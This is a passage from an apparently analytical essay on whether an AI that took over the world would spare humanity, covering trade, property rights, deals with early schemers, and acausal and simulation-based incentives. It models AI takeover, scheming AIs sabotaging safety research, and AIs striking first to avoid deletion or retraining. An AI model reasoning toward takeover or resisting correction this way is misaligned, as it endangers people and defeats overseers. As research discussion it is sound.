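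| Country | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns | 30 of each, alone | 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia can make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania can make only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and they swap 15 hot dogs for 30 buns. Each ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, and works fewer hours than it would without trade.

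The calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. Freedonia saves one hour in 26 by trading. If it could seize Sylvania's fields without a fight and save two hours by farming them itself, it would gain more by getting rid of the Sylvanians. Ricardo's law compares trading only with not trading, so it doesn't show that trading is better than conquest.

A human body runs on about 100 watts. Suppose, in round figures, that crops turn 1 per cent of sunlight into food and solar panels turn 20 per cent into electricity. Feeding one person then takes 10,000 watts of sunlight, from which an AI could get 2,000 watts of electricity. If the AI controlled the land, it would gain from keeping the person only if their work was worth more to it than anything else it could do with those 2,000 watts. If a robot could do the same work on 500 watts, the AI would never give more than 500 watts for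 it. The person would starve on that, so the gains from trade that Ricardo described would be possible only with a worker who didn't need to eat.

Salib and Goldstein accept this for an AI that is short of energy, which they expect would seize the world's power supply and let people starve. But they think an AI that was short of computer chips might hire people, because people don't need chips to live. Their example is an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Any chips it used to steer repair robots would not be finding primes, so it might instead give people energy or vaccine formulas in return for maintaining its servers. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI would never run out of better uses for its chips, however intelligent it became.

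This requires chips to stay scarce while energy is plentiful. Factories turn energy and raw materials into chips, so an AI with enough time could probably build more chips until energy was the scarce resource again. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might solve an energy shortage with fusion reactors, but the waste heat from enough reactors on Earth would endanger people. The case for human labour is therefore strongest while AIs are already better than people at most tasks but cannot yet build chips and robots quickly. That period might last years, but an AI could wait for it to end.

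An AI might also value information about people, perhaps to sell to aliens, but it could record that without keeping anyone alive.

### Ants, horses, cows and colonised peoples

Katja Grace (2023) disputes the common argument that AIs wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She argues that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, so they might work for $5 a day. Based on the weeks a colony of meat ants takes to strip a carcass, she estimates that it could move about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes, or leave our houses in exchange for a plate of honey. Grace thinks we don't make these deals because we can't tell ants what we want,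 whereas AIs could tell us, and perhaps because an ant can't remember a promise.

The comparison with ants therefore doesn't show that the weak have nothing to trade with the strong. But ants can do many things that people can't, whereas Grace grants that AIs will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. She expects people to stay useful in some niches for a while. She also notes that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way, which saves the stronger party the effort of killing it. That offer is worth something only while killing takes effort, and the people who moved would still need somewhere to live.

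Unlike ants, horses could follow instructions, and they had useful work to do. Many were slaughtered anyway after the car arrived because, as Yudkowsky points out, a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it needs to live. But people differ from horses in owning property, including nearly all the world's land and capital. If they lost their jobs, they could live on rent or dividends for as long as AIs respected their property.

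Cows are still useful to people, and more than a billion are alive, though farmers kill most of them young. Soares thinks people keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into anything more useful, and that the population might collapse once laboratories can grow meat. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. His point applies better to the land and energy people use than to their atoms, since a body weighs perhaps 70 kilograms and the planet has plenty of carbon. People could survive by trade only if they were the best available use of everything they consume.

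The closest comparison is with colonised peoples, who could talk to the colonists, held land and had goods to sell. Europeans traded with Native Americans and took their land anyway. Yudkowsky argues this happened because their labour was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. Being able to bargain did not protect them from stronger colonists who wanted their land more than their goods, and who still enforced property rights among themselves.

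### Property and precedent

Matthew Barnett wrote in 2024 that Salib and Goldstein's article matched many of his own thoughts, but he puts more faith in property law. He expects many AIs to share power under one legal system, with none strong enough to defeat all the others. They could grow very rich by selling their labour, so they would have little need to risk a war. They would also want the law to protect them from one another and from newer AIs that might make them obsolete, and stealing from humans would weaken that protection. Barnett compares humans with people over 80, who do little paid work but whose wealth society doesn't confiscate. If it did, everyone else would worry about losing their own.

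A small calculation shows how strong this reason could be. Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth, and the AIs could seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Suppose also that doing so would raise each AI's risk of later losing everything by *δ*. An AI that values wealth in proportion to its amount gains from the theft only if

h > δ.

If people owned 0.01 per cent of the world's wealth, an extra risk of one in 10,000 would be enough to deter AIs from stealing it. Owning so little compared with the AIs would partly protect people. Yet 0.01 per cent of the cosmic endowment, at Ord's low estimate, is more than 12 million stars for each person now alive.

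The weakness is that *δ* might be almost zero. AIs could agree that property rights protect only AIs, as the colonists did with their own property. If every AI understood this exception, robbing humans would not make any of them fear being robbed next. One of Barnett's critics expects that AIs able to take over together would share the resources among themselves and not with humans. Barnett doubts that all AIs would naturally unite against all humans, which is a reasonable doubt, since some AIs might have human owners or customers they wanted to keep. He also thinks AIs might leave old laws in place because everyone already relies on them.

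Property norms could therefore protect people even from AIs far stronger than humanity, provided that power stayed divided among the AIs and the legal system survived the transition. These norms would not restrain a single AI that had defeated every rival. If humans kept their property while AIs lawfully grew rich, there would have been no takeover in Greenblatt's sense.

### Contracts that make peace pay

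Salib and Goldstein want to change the law before AIs become that strong. An AI is now its developer's property, so the developer can delete or retrain it if its goals seem unsuitable. A capable AI would expect this and have reason to strike first. In their model, each side chooses whether to attack the other or ignore it. If both attack, each gets 1,000 units of value. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would get more if neither attacked than if both did.

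A peace treaty between humans and AIs would not solve this, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. If each bargain earns each side 3 units, each will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 bargains, more than it could have gained by attacking. Each side would then keep the peace because it expected further trade.

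The result assumes that the attacker cannot use its winnings to produce anything more. If it could use them to earn *g* units in each later period, then after *N* periods attacking would be worth 5,000 + *gN*, compared with 3*N* from trading. Trade would never catch up if *g* were 3 or more. An AI that could build its own replacements for human workers would be in that position. Impatience also matters, because if the attacker valued each bargain over 0.06 per cent less than the one before, the total value of trading would never reach 5,000. That is less of a problem if the two sides make thousands of bargains a day, since so little time passes between them.

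War also destroys things, which gives both sides a reason to settle. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than that. But if the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, people could expect about 1 to 2 per cent from a settlement. Their share would shrink towards nothing as the AI's victory became more certain and less destructive.

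Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade is associated with peace, including a review that found about twice as many studies supporting this as the opposite. But these studies concern human groups, none of which could manufacture a substitute for the other. Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to moderate-power AIs, a category they think could include AIs far more capable than humans. They say that if the first AI people considered for rights were already a high-power one, people would die whether or not they granted the rights.

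Their proposal also carries a risk that an AI would use its earnings to buy the means of taking over. They would make an AI's rights conditional on not doing this, and would not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves. Mutual attack would still be a stable outcome in their model, because neither side would want to keep the peace if it expected the other to attack. To avoid it, each would have to trust the other to prefer trade.

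### Deals before a takeover

People could also bargain with a misaligned AI while it is still weak. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose paying such an AI to help prevent a takeover by its successors. A schemer is an AI that secretly and strategically works against its developers, and an "early" one has no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future.

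Under the proposed deal, the AI would reveal that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. The company would give money to a foundation set up to serve the AI's interests. The foundation would probably invest most of it until researchers had better tools for checking whether the AI had done what it agreed to. The AI could then spend the money on anything harmless, such as more time to think about its values.

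An early schemer might accept because its other prospects are poor. Its developers will soon replace it, and the next model may want something else entirely. If developers couldn't align the early AI, it may not be able to align its successor either, especially in secret. To see why its weakness matters, suppose it thinks it has a probability *p* of winning the whole future by itself, and believes with probability *q* that people will keep their promise. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, it should accept a share *f* of the future only if

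f > p / q.

An AI that thought humans were 50 per cent likely to honour a deal would want more than 2 per cent of the future if it had a 1 per cent chance of winning, and all of it if it had a 50 per cent chance. An AI content with modest resources would settle for much less, and a commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thinks buying off such AIs would take a tiny fraction of future resources.

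The formula also shows that a deal is worth more if the AI can trust humans to keep it. Redwood Research considers the lack of this trust the main obstacle. An AI can't sue a company that refuses to pay. The company might exploit what it learned during the negotiation, while the AI would by default forget that the negotiation happened. Developers also give models false information, as Anthropic did in its server-room experiment, so a model has reason to suspect that any offer is another test. A foundation with legally bound trustees would help, because the AI would then mainly have to trust the foundation. A record of paying smaller debts promptly would also help.

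*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* builds on this proposal and on Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*. It favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that the AI does not have to rely on long-term human promises. This seems sensible, though it limits how much people can offer an AI that wants a share of the distant future.

Such deals could reduce the chance of a takeover, but a later AI that took over anyway would owe people nothing. People might instead help a stronger AI in exchange for its promise to spare them. But once it held all the power, nobody could enforce that promise, so it would need some other reason to keep it, such as a dislike of breaking its word or a belief that some distant party would reward it for sparing people.

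## Acausal trade, simulations and reputation as reasons to spare people

An AI that had taken over Earth would still not know what lay beyond it. Other civilisations might exist, some with powerful AIs of their own, and the world the AI had conquered might be an artificial test. Such possibilities could give it a reason to spare people even if it felt nothing for them and nobody on Earth could reward or punish it. Writers have proposed four mechanisms:

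- **Simulation uncertainty.** The AI might be living in a simulation whose owners reward mercy.
- **Acausal trade.** This is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other does. A civilisation that kept control of its own AIs could devote some resources to what a misaligned AI wants, in return for mercy towards people it can never reach.
- **Evidential cooperation.** The AI's choice to be kind might be evidence that similar agents elsewhere choose the same, and it might gain from their kindness.
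- **Reputation.** The AI might one day meet a power that treats it according to how it treated its makers.

A small inducement might be enough to make an AI spare people, since a patient AI would lose only about 15 trillionths of the cosmic endowment by waiting a month to protect them. The harder questions are whether anyone elsewhere would offer one and whether the AI would act on that possibility.

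### Newcomb's problem

A civilisation in another galaxy cannot see what an AI does to people, at least not in time to respond, so the AI could take what it was offered for sparing them and kill them anyway. Whether a rational agent would do this depends on a question that decision theorists have long disputed.

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes, and you must decide whether to take both or only the closed one. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The contents are already fixed when you choose.

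Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, compare two answers to Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory holds fixed everything outside the agent's control and picks the act with the best result. The contents of the closed box are already settled, so it recommends taking both boxes, which yields an extra $1,000 for certain. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good the worlds in which the agent performs it are likely to be. People who take only the closed box nearly always find the million, so it recommends taking only that box and leaving the $1,000.

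Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third approach, functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of reasoning that a good predictor has also worked through. It too recommends taking one box. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, argues for taking both boxes even when both are transparent, though it accepts that most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

An AI that reasoned causally would have no reason to trade with a civilisation it could never contact, because it would treat that civilisation's behaviour as fixed. An AI that reasoned in either of the other ways might trade. Competition would not necessarily favour such AIs, because reasoning in this way does not guarantee that an agent gathers more resources, as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out.

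| Mechanism | How the AI must make decisions | What it must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation uncertainty | Any of these theories will do | It could be any of the AIs, real or simulated, that see what it sees, and enough of the simulators reward mercy |
| Acausal trade | Evidentially or functionally | Enough civilisations keep control of their AIs, can predict what it does, and will pay |
| Evidential cooperation | Evidentially, or in some similar way | The world contains many agents that reason as it does, and some of them care about people |
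| Reputation | Any of these theories will do | It may meet a power that can find out what it did and will care |

### The chance of being in a simulation

Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007 that people should make a promise to any future rogue AI, as Turchin (2021) recounts in *Message to Any Future AI*. If humanity built a friendly superintelligence, Nelson would have it recreate the rogue AI that might have arisen instead and run that AI in a simulated world. If the copy destroyed the simulated humanity, the friendly AI would switch it off. A real rogue AI could not be sure that it was not the copy, so it would have a reason to spare humanity. Nelson also promised to ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best, and then to act as if he had made that one. Turchin objects that a rogue AI might doubt that Nelson would ever have a friendly AI to ask.

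In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) notes that the idea reappeared briefly in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from one's own position as an observer. If an AI takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, its beliefs about who might be running the simulation may influence what it does.

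Suppose that sparing people costs an AI a share *c* of everything it could win, that it has a probability *p* of being in a simulation whose owners reward mercy, and that the reward is a share *r* of a real universe. It loses *c* if its world is real and gains *r* if it is not, so sparing people pays when

p × r > (1 − p) × c.

If *c* is a billionth, *p* is one in a million and *r* is 1 per cent (all invented figures), the expected gain from sparing people is 10⁻⁸ and the expected loss is just under 10⁻⁹, so the gain is about ten times the loss. Sparing people would still break even if the chance of being in such a simulation were one in 10 million. The calculation assumes that the AI would gain nothing by killing simulated people, and that it values a share of the simulators' universe as much as a share of its own.

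### Matolcsi's proposal

Matolcsi's offer is much less generous. He proposes that if humanity keeps control of its AIs and spreads through the universe, it spend a small part of its wealth simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would only have to fool an AI that is just capable enough to take over.

After taking over, the AI would have to prevent anyone from building a rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It would then have to rewrite its own code so that it would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. In return, it would get 10 planets in the real universe. An AI that harmed people, or that started testing whether its world was real before it had rewritten its code, would get at most a server to run on.

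The order matters because the AI would become more confident that its universe was real as it spread through space, since nobody would bother to simulate so much of it. By then, it would already have made itself unable to harm people.

A real AI that accepted would give up one planet, and a simulated one would gain ten. Sparing people is worthwhile if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the AI must think it has more than a one in 11 chance of being in such a simulation. This threshold is far higher than in the illustration, where the reward was 10 million times what the AI gave up. Matolcsi would meet it by running so many simulations that an AI in this position was more likely to be in one than not.

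Matolcsi accepts that the delay could lose the AI far more than a planet. He argues that if other expanding civilisations exist, the nearest must be at least 100 million light years away, or they would already have taken Earth. A year's delay would let them claim some of the space the AI could have had, which he estimates at no more than one part in 100 million. With rivals that close on every side, the loss would be nearer three parts in 100 million, by the same reasoning about volumes that gives Ord's figure. He therefore suggests a budget of about one part in 10 million of humanity's resources. Raising this would not take many people, since if everyone now alive inherited an equal share of the universe, 80 people would together own one part in 100 million.

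An AI that suspects it is in a simulation might test this by attempting enormous calculations, since the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation of it could provide. Matolcsi replies that an advanced civilisation could alter the AI's senses and even its thoughts, and that the AI could not know what kind of computers existed outside. His rules also discourage testing, since an AI that tests before binding itself loses the reward.

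It is harder to know who the simulators would be. A commenter on the proposal suggests that civilisations descended from crows or elephants might reward mercy to those animals, so people who take the argument seriously should perhaps already be kinder to crows. Matolcsi thinks the cases differ, because some of humanity's descendants would remember fearing that an AI would kill their families, whereas no crow ever hoped that its descendants would make such an offer to primates. He accepts that an AI might find so many possible simulators that it gave up guessing what they wanted, but thinks this is unlikely.

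The offer would do little to prevent violence during the takeover itself. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed, but an AI would accept a smaller reward for better odds of winning a whole universe. He expects it would not attack Papua New Guinea for no reason, but might well attack the United States if this brought it closer to control.

### Trade with branches that survived

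Matolcsi regards his scheme as a form of acausal trade. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, random particle events split history into branches that cannot contact each other. Humanity might keep control of its AIs in some branches and lose it in others. If the AI that took over wanted paperclips, people could make some for it in the branches they controlled, and in exchange it could leave people alive in the branches it controlled. Both would gain, because people care far more about saving one Earth than about owning ten extra planets, while the AI would rather have ten planets than one.

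Greenblatt notes in his comments on Matolcsi's post that the simulations may be unnecessary. If the AI follows evidential or functional decision theory, the survivors need only predict accurately what it would do. Doing without simulations would also avoid creating people who live through a simulated takeover, a prospect that troubles Matolcsi. He would rather use actors or beings without experiences or, failing that, give the simulated people an afterlife good enough that they were glad to have existed.

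After winning, an AI could also simulate its younger self many times, rewarding ruthlessness, so that the young AI would think it was unlikely to be in a simulation run by humans. Suppose a share *w* of civilisations like ours keep control, and each runs *s* simulations. An AI that won would need only about *ws/q* simulations to lower its younger self's estimate of the chance of being in a human simulation to *q*. Matolcsi answers that running the simulations is easy, but that to change the young AI's mind, the older one would have to offer more than people who are willing to give many planets for one Earth.

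This exchange suggests that the number of simulations is a distraction. If each surviving civilisation pays *r* to every simulated AI that spares people, the odds that a given AI is simulated are *ws* to 1 − *w*, so mercy pays when

w × s × r > (1 − w) × c.

The product *s* × *r* is the total reward that a surviving civilisation gives. A million simulations with small rewards give the AI the same expected gain as one simulation with a reward a million times larger. The expected gain therefore depends on how many civilisations survive and how much of their wealth they will spend. The table shows the least that each would have to give to make up for the AI's delay, using Ord's rate of loss.

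| Share of civilisations that keep control | Payment for one month's delay | Payment for one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.14 billionths of their resources | 1.6 billionths |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 billionths | 180 billionths |
| 1 in a million | 15 millionths | 180 millionths |
| 1 in a billion | 1.5% | 18% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 15% | more than they have |

The table assumes that the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, wherever they are, and trusts the survivors to keep their side of the trade. Matolcsi's budget of one part in 10 million would compensate for a month's delay even if only one civilisation in 1,000 survived. If nearby rivals raised the loss from delay to three parts in 100 million a year, the same budget would compensate for a year's delay only if nearly a quarter of civilisations survived.

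The number of simulations does matter to an AI that cares only about its own survival. Matolcsi thinks people could demand much more from such an AI. Under his plan, simulators would guarantee the AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values and protected the old AI. They would give it a 50 per cent chance if it only spared people, and at most 25 per cent if it harmed them unnecessarily. Greenblatt doubts that people would gain much from this, because other civilisations would also make demands of an AI so easily swayed. Matolcsi conceded that this part of his plan was less likely to work than he had thought.

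### Soares's objections

Soares had already argued against hopes of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He was responding to people who thought that AIs using functional decision theory, or something like it, would be friendly to one another and might leave humanity a few stars. He describes an agent facing two boxes that someone has filled without regard to what it will choose. An agent of this kind takes both, since it never had any attachment to taking one box. In the same way, an AI that makes paperclips cooperates only when cooperating yields more paperclips. His case, including points he made in the comments beneath the post, runs roughly as follows:

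1. An AI will spare people only if it gets more of what it wants by doing so.
2. The people it has defeated have nothing to offer, and they cannot pay it with resources that it gave them.
3. Anyone who does pay can buy only as much as the payment is worth to the AI.
4. The surviving branches may be too few to pay, may be unable to tell which AI to pay, or may prefer to spend their wealth on something else.
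5. The AI will not fall for a simulation, or will not care that it might be in one.

Matolcsi accepts the first three points and designed his offer around them, so he asks for one planet rather than half the universe. Another commenter calls this sort of trade a multiplier on success, meaning that people can use it to spread the benefits of the worlds in which they succeed but not to increase the number of those worlds. Soares at first criticized the proposal for asking the AI to give up everything, but withdrew the criticism after Greenblatt corrected him.

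**Too few surviving branches.** Soares distinguishes our uncertainty about the future from the range of futures that will actually happen. Someone might give humanity a 20 per cent chance of survival and still think that nearly all branches from here end the same way, without knowing which way. If survival required 75 quantum events to go right, each with even odds, one branch in 2⁷⁵ would survive, or about one in 4 × 10²². The cosmic endowment contains roughly 4 × 10²² stars, so even if the survivors spent everything they had, they could buy each losing branch only about one star.

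Greenblatt and Matolcsi reply that Soares's own career suggests the survivors are not that rare. Suppose Soares's existence reduces the risk of takeover by one in 10 billion. A tiny chance event around his conception could have produced somebody else, so a single such event can shift the outcome by about one in 10 billion, and 75 of them must be able to shift it at least as much. Soares answered that he had meant the 2⁷⁵ figure for people who could already hear the AI's factories approaching, not for people in 2024. He agrees that branches that split off earlier have better odds, but their inhabitants are less like us and have many more doomed populations to save.

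This reply weakens Soares's figure but does not establish that trade would work. Greenblatt admits that survival in only one branch in 10 billion would be "rough" for trade. As the table shows, trade could not then compensate the AI for a year's delay. Matolcsi sees no reason to count only branches that split off recently, because any civilisation similar enough to have had the same worries might make the same offer.

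**Choosing which AI to reward.** Humans might lose to an AI that wants paperclips in one branch and to an AI that wants gold obelisks in another. Survivors in other branches could not reward every such AI, but in each surviving branch they could pick one possible AI at random and reward it. If one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the AIs that win has a particular goal, one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the AIs that survivors reward will also have it. A rarer goal therefore gets less total reward, but proportionally fewer AIs have that goal, so the reward per AI stays the same.

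Soares objected that survivors would draw from AIs that seemed plausible rather than from those that existed. He compared this to a box of gas that began squeezed into one corner. It is easy to describe a plausible current arrangement of the particles, but extremely hard to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Nearly everything the survivors gave would therefore go to AIs that never existed.

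Matolcsi thought this was wrong, because the AI would find it just as hard to tell a real history from a plausible one. He offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would conclude. While they were drafting the terms, Soares conceded that his argument was "straightforwardly incorrect". Civilisations could, for instance, watch real planets where life had evolved and wait for an AI there to take over. Another commenter still thought Soares's original argument was right, since an AI that reasoned perfectly could notice that simulators would never have chosen its world. Soares kept his broader view that the arrangement amounts to the AI selling people to aliens.

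Soares guesses that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two smaller ones, so the survivors might not want to give up resources for the trade. Matolcsi replies that a small minority of them could supply enough. He adds that anyone who warns parents about their children's deaths should not object to using a billionth of the future's resources to save those children.

Matolcsi also wanted to commit himself in advance, because he feared he would lose interest once he and his friends were safe. Shlegeris advised him to promise only to think carefully about the scheme later, since acausal trade might be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, doubted that a promise would bind anyone, just as a rich adult would ignore a childhood oath to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi settled on a weaker pledge, to argue for the scheme and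 help pay for it if no serious objection emerges. If an AI thought such pledges had only an even chance of being kept, the survivors would have to offer twice as much to compensate.

Soares thinks that an AI with goals for the outside world would choose whatever produces the most paperclips overall, regardless of how many simulated copies of it exist. Greenblatt agrees, so he relies on compensating the AI and not on the number of simulations. An AI that cared only about its own experiences, weighted by the number of copies having them, might do what the simulators wanted. But Soares argues that this AI would be better off if nobody had created the copies, which makes the offer a threat, and that a sensible agent refuses to give in to threats. Matolcsi says he would treat even an uncooperative AI well enough for it to be glad it existed.

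Matolcsi also considers that an AI might not reason this way. He thinks many shrewd politicians would dismiss the idea of giving up a real planet to please unseen simulators, and he can't rule out that an AI would react the same way. Most of the other commenters assumed that the AI would make perfect decisions.

### Insurance between civilisations

Greenblatt suggests that civilisations could pool their risk. For example, three planets might each have an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to their AI. The inhabitants of each would give as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying, and they agree that any planet that keeps control will give the others' AIs resources in return for sparing people. This raises each population's chance of surviving from 50 to 87.5 per cent, because people die only if all three planets lose control, which has a one in eight chance.

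Most of the civilisations will never meet, so they could not sign such an agreement. Each would have to reason that it should give up resources if it wins, because it would have wanted others to do so if it had lost. Causal decision theory does not support giving up resources once a civilisation knows it has won. Functional decision theory may, although Soares, who helped to develop it, disputes how far it applies here.

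Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who wants to join an insurance pool against cancer. People who can see that they are healthy will not accept him, though some might help out of charity. Greenblatt answers that everyone would have wanted to join at age ten, before anyone had started smoking. He also thinks humanity's prospects are not so obviously hopeless, since he understood Soares to put the chance of takeover at about 85 per cent. Even in the worst tenth of cases, Greenblatt argues, more than one in 1,000 of the civilisations that now look about as competent as ours should keep control. By the figures in the table, those few could rescue all the rest using well under a millionth of their resources.

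Two doubts remain despite this reply. Civilisations that face the same technical problem may fail together, leaving few able to trade with the AI. Other parties may also make the AI offers, and it would have to prefer the one made on behalf of people. For example, an AI in another branch might promise to make paperclips if this one will make staples. Soares adds that the pool's members might find it easier to simulate the dead than to trade with the AI for their survival.

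Greenblatt made a "wild guess" that, if other civilisations' kindness had not already been enough, such schemes had a 35 per cent chance of mattering, or 20 per cent if Soares was right about the danger. In 2025 he seemed more optimistic about outside help in general, estimating an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to spare people and about a 50 per cent chance that it would care about them itself. If the 85 per cent includes all the cases where the AI itself cares, compensation from others would supply the motive in about 70 per cent of the remaining cases.

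### Evidential cooperation

Caspar Oesterheld developed the idea that agents in a very large universe might cooperate merely because they reason alike. If an AI concludes that it should leave something for others, this is evidence that agents who think similarly will reach the same conclusion. This doesn't require anyone to run simulations or predict what a particular agent will do.

Suppose that *N* other agents face similar choices and that the AI's decision to make a small sacrifice raises the probability of each making an equal one by *d*. Suppose also that the AI values a fraction *f* of what each of them gives up as highly as its own resources. On evidential decision theory, the sacrifice is worthwhile when

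N × d × f > 1.

With a million other agents, a rise of one percentage point and a fraction of one in 1,000, the left side is 10, so the AI gains ten times what it gives up. These figures are invented, but the size of the sacrifice cancels out of the formula, so the AI's decision depends only on how many similar agents there are and how much their kindness benefits it.

The weak point is *f*. An AI that wanted paperclips would gain from this cooperation only if other AIs left something for goals like its own, rather than sparing only their own makers. The cooperation therefore has to cover the goals of everyone taking part, and people benefit only if some participants care about them. Those participants would most likely be civilisations that kept control of their AIs, and it is unclear how closely their reasoning would resemble that of an AI that had overthrown its makers.

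Soares and Matolcsi disagreed about a similar link between our decisions and those of more fortunate civilisations. Matolcsi argued that our willingness to give up resources to save others is evidence that others are willing too, so our decision helps to save us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman from a burning building and says he would do the same if he were bigger. The child's resolve does almost nothing to save her. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for civilisations very unlike ours, but not for branches containing genetic copies of people now alive, who would probably decide much as we do. One commenter gave a 15 per cent chance that humanity would survive a takeover through something like evidential cooperation, but said he was very uncertain how it would work out.

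### Reputation with powers the AI may meet

An AI could spare people for the sake of its reputation without following any unusual theory of choice. If it might later meet a power that could help or harm it, and that would judge it by how it had treated its makers, it could gain by sparing them. If the chance of such a meeting is one in a million, and a good record would be worth a thousandth of everything the AI has, the expected gain is a billionth of what it has. That is enough to justify more than five years' delay at Ord's rate of loss.

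Bostrom calls such powers the "cosmic host" and suggests that a new superintelligence might have reason to follow their shared norms. Turchin describes Bostrom's earlier "Hail Mary" suggestion, in which developers would try to give their AI the goal of following the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere.

Turchin addresses a future AI directly, offering about 40 arguments that killing people would be a mistake whatever its goals. He hopes an AI will read them before it becomes powerful. He asks it to spend a millionth of its resources on behaving as a benevolent AI would, which for an AI that held a galaxy would be the output of about 100,000 stars. He estimates that publishing the message raises humanity's chance of survival by about 1 per cent. *epistle to the successor*, another open letter to a future AI, gives it self-interested reasons not to replace people, but acknowledges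 that it cannot predict what the AI will want.

Many of Turchin's arguments resemble Pascal's wager, which holds that even a small chance of an enormous reward is worth pursuing. An AI might ignore all such arguments to protect itself from trickery. It might also notice that they work in both directions, since some unknown power could reward it for killing people. Turchin replies that the choices are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can still kill them later but cannot undo killing them. This seems right, but the AI also permanently loses some galaxies by waiting, so the argument again depends on how few it loses.

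How soon the AI would meet another civilisation is uncertain. *why asi might preserve its progenitors* draws on the "grabby aliens" model of Robin Hanson and colleagues, in which expanding civilisations are rare and so young that their light has not reached us yet. If the nearest is at least 100 million light years away, as Matolcsi argues, and both sides expand at nearly the speed of light, they would meet no sooner than about 50 million years from now. An AI that valued everything 1 per cent less for each year of delay would give that meeting almost no weight. If it instead discounted the future by one part in 80 million a year, it would still count about half the meeting's value.

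The other power would also need to find out whether the AI had really spared people. The AI would have had millions of years to destroy evidence, forge records or breed a new population of humans to display. Keeping the original people alive might be the most convincing proof of mercy, but an AI that only wanted something to show could save their brain scans instead. Soares expects that aliens it met might trade for those scans.

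## People kept as stored records or simulations

An AI that wanted something to show or sell to another civilisation would not necessarily need living people. It could destroy everyone's bodies and keep information about them, in any of five forms:

- A scan that nobody ever runs. The AI records a brain in enough detail to emulate it, then leaves the file alone.
- A scan that somebody runs later, perhaps after buying it.
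- A scan that the AI runs at once, so that the person wakes as an upload.
- A preserved brain, frozen or fixed with chemicals, which the AI could scan or revive later.
- A newly invented human inside a simulation of history, who resembles the people of the time but is not a copy of anyone.

The invented human preserves something about humanity in general, but no particular person.

### Why an AI would keep records

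A stored record of a person needs no food, air or land. It might also have scientific value, since an AI that expected to meet other evolved species could learn about them by studying humans.

The AI might also store people in order to trade them. In his 2022 essay on decision theory, Soares describes an AI that wants only paperclips and kills everyone, but first scans human brains in case it later meets aliens who would trade paperclips for them. Friendly aliens might accept and give the people a small part of their territory to live in. He repeats in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that such a trade is plausible. He also thinks it a simpler hope than acausal trade, because the two sides would actually meet.

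A commenter there asked why aliens would want a human zoo if the AI did not, then suggested that there may be many alien civilisations, so a few might care about people even if the average one does not.

Another commenter, in a related discussion, guesses that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of meeting aliens and that preserving humans would matter in one such meeting out of ten, which gives a 1 per cent chance that the records turn out to be useful. On Greenblatt's and Ord's figures, the delay to upload everyone might lose the AI about a billion stars. If the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, the aliens would have to offer 100 billion stars to make the delay worthwhile, or about 12 for each person now alive.

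Covering the AI's loss from scanning everyone would be a lot to ask of charitable strangers, but the AI could reduce that loss by scanning fewer people. Most of it comes from delaying its industry while machines collect eight billion people. The AI could scan the million who were easiest to reach without waiting for the rest. That might satisfy both its scientific curiosity and its customers, so neither motive gives it much reason to record everyone.

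### The weight of eight billion brains

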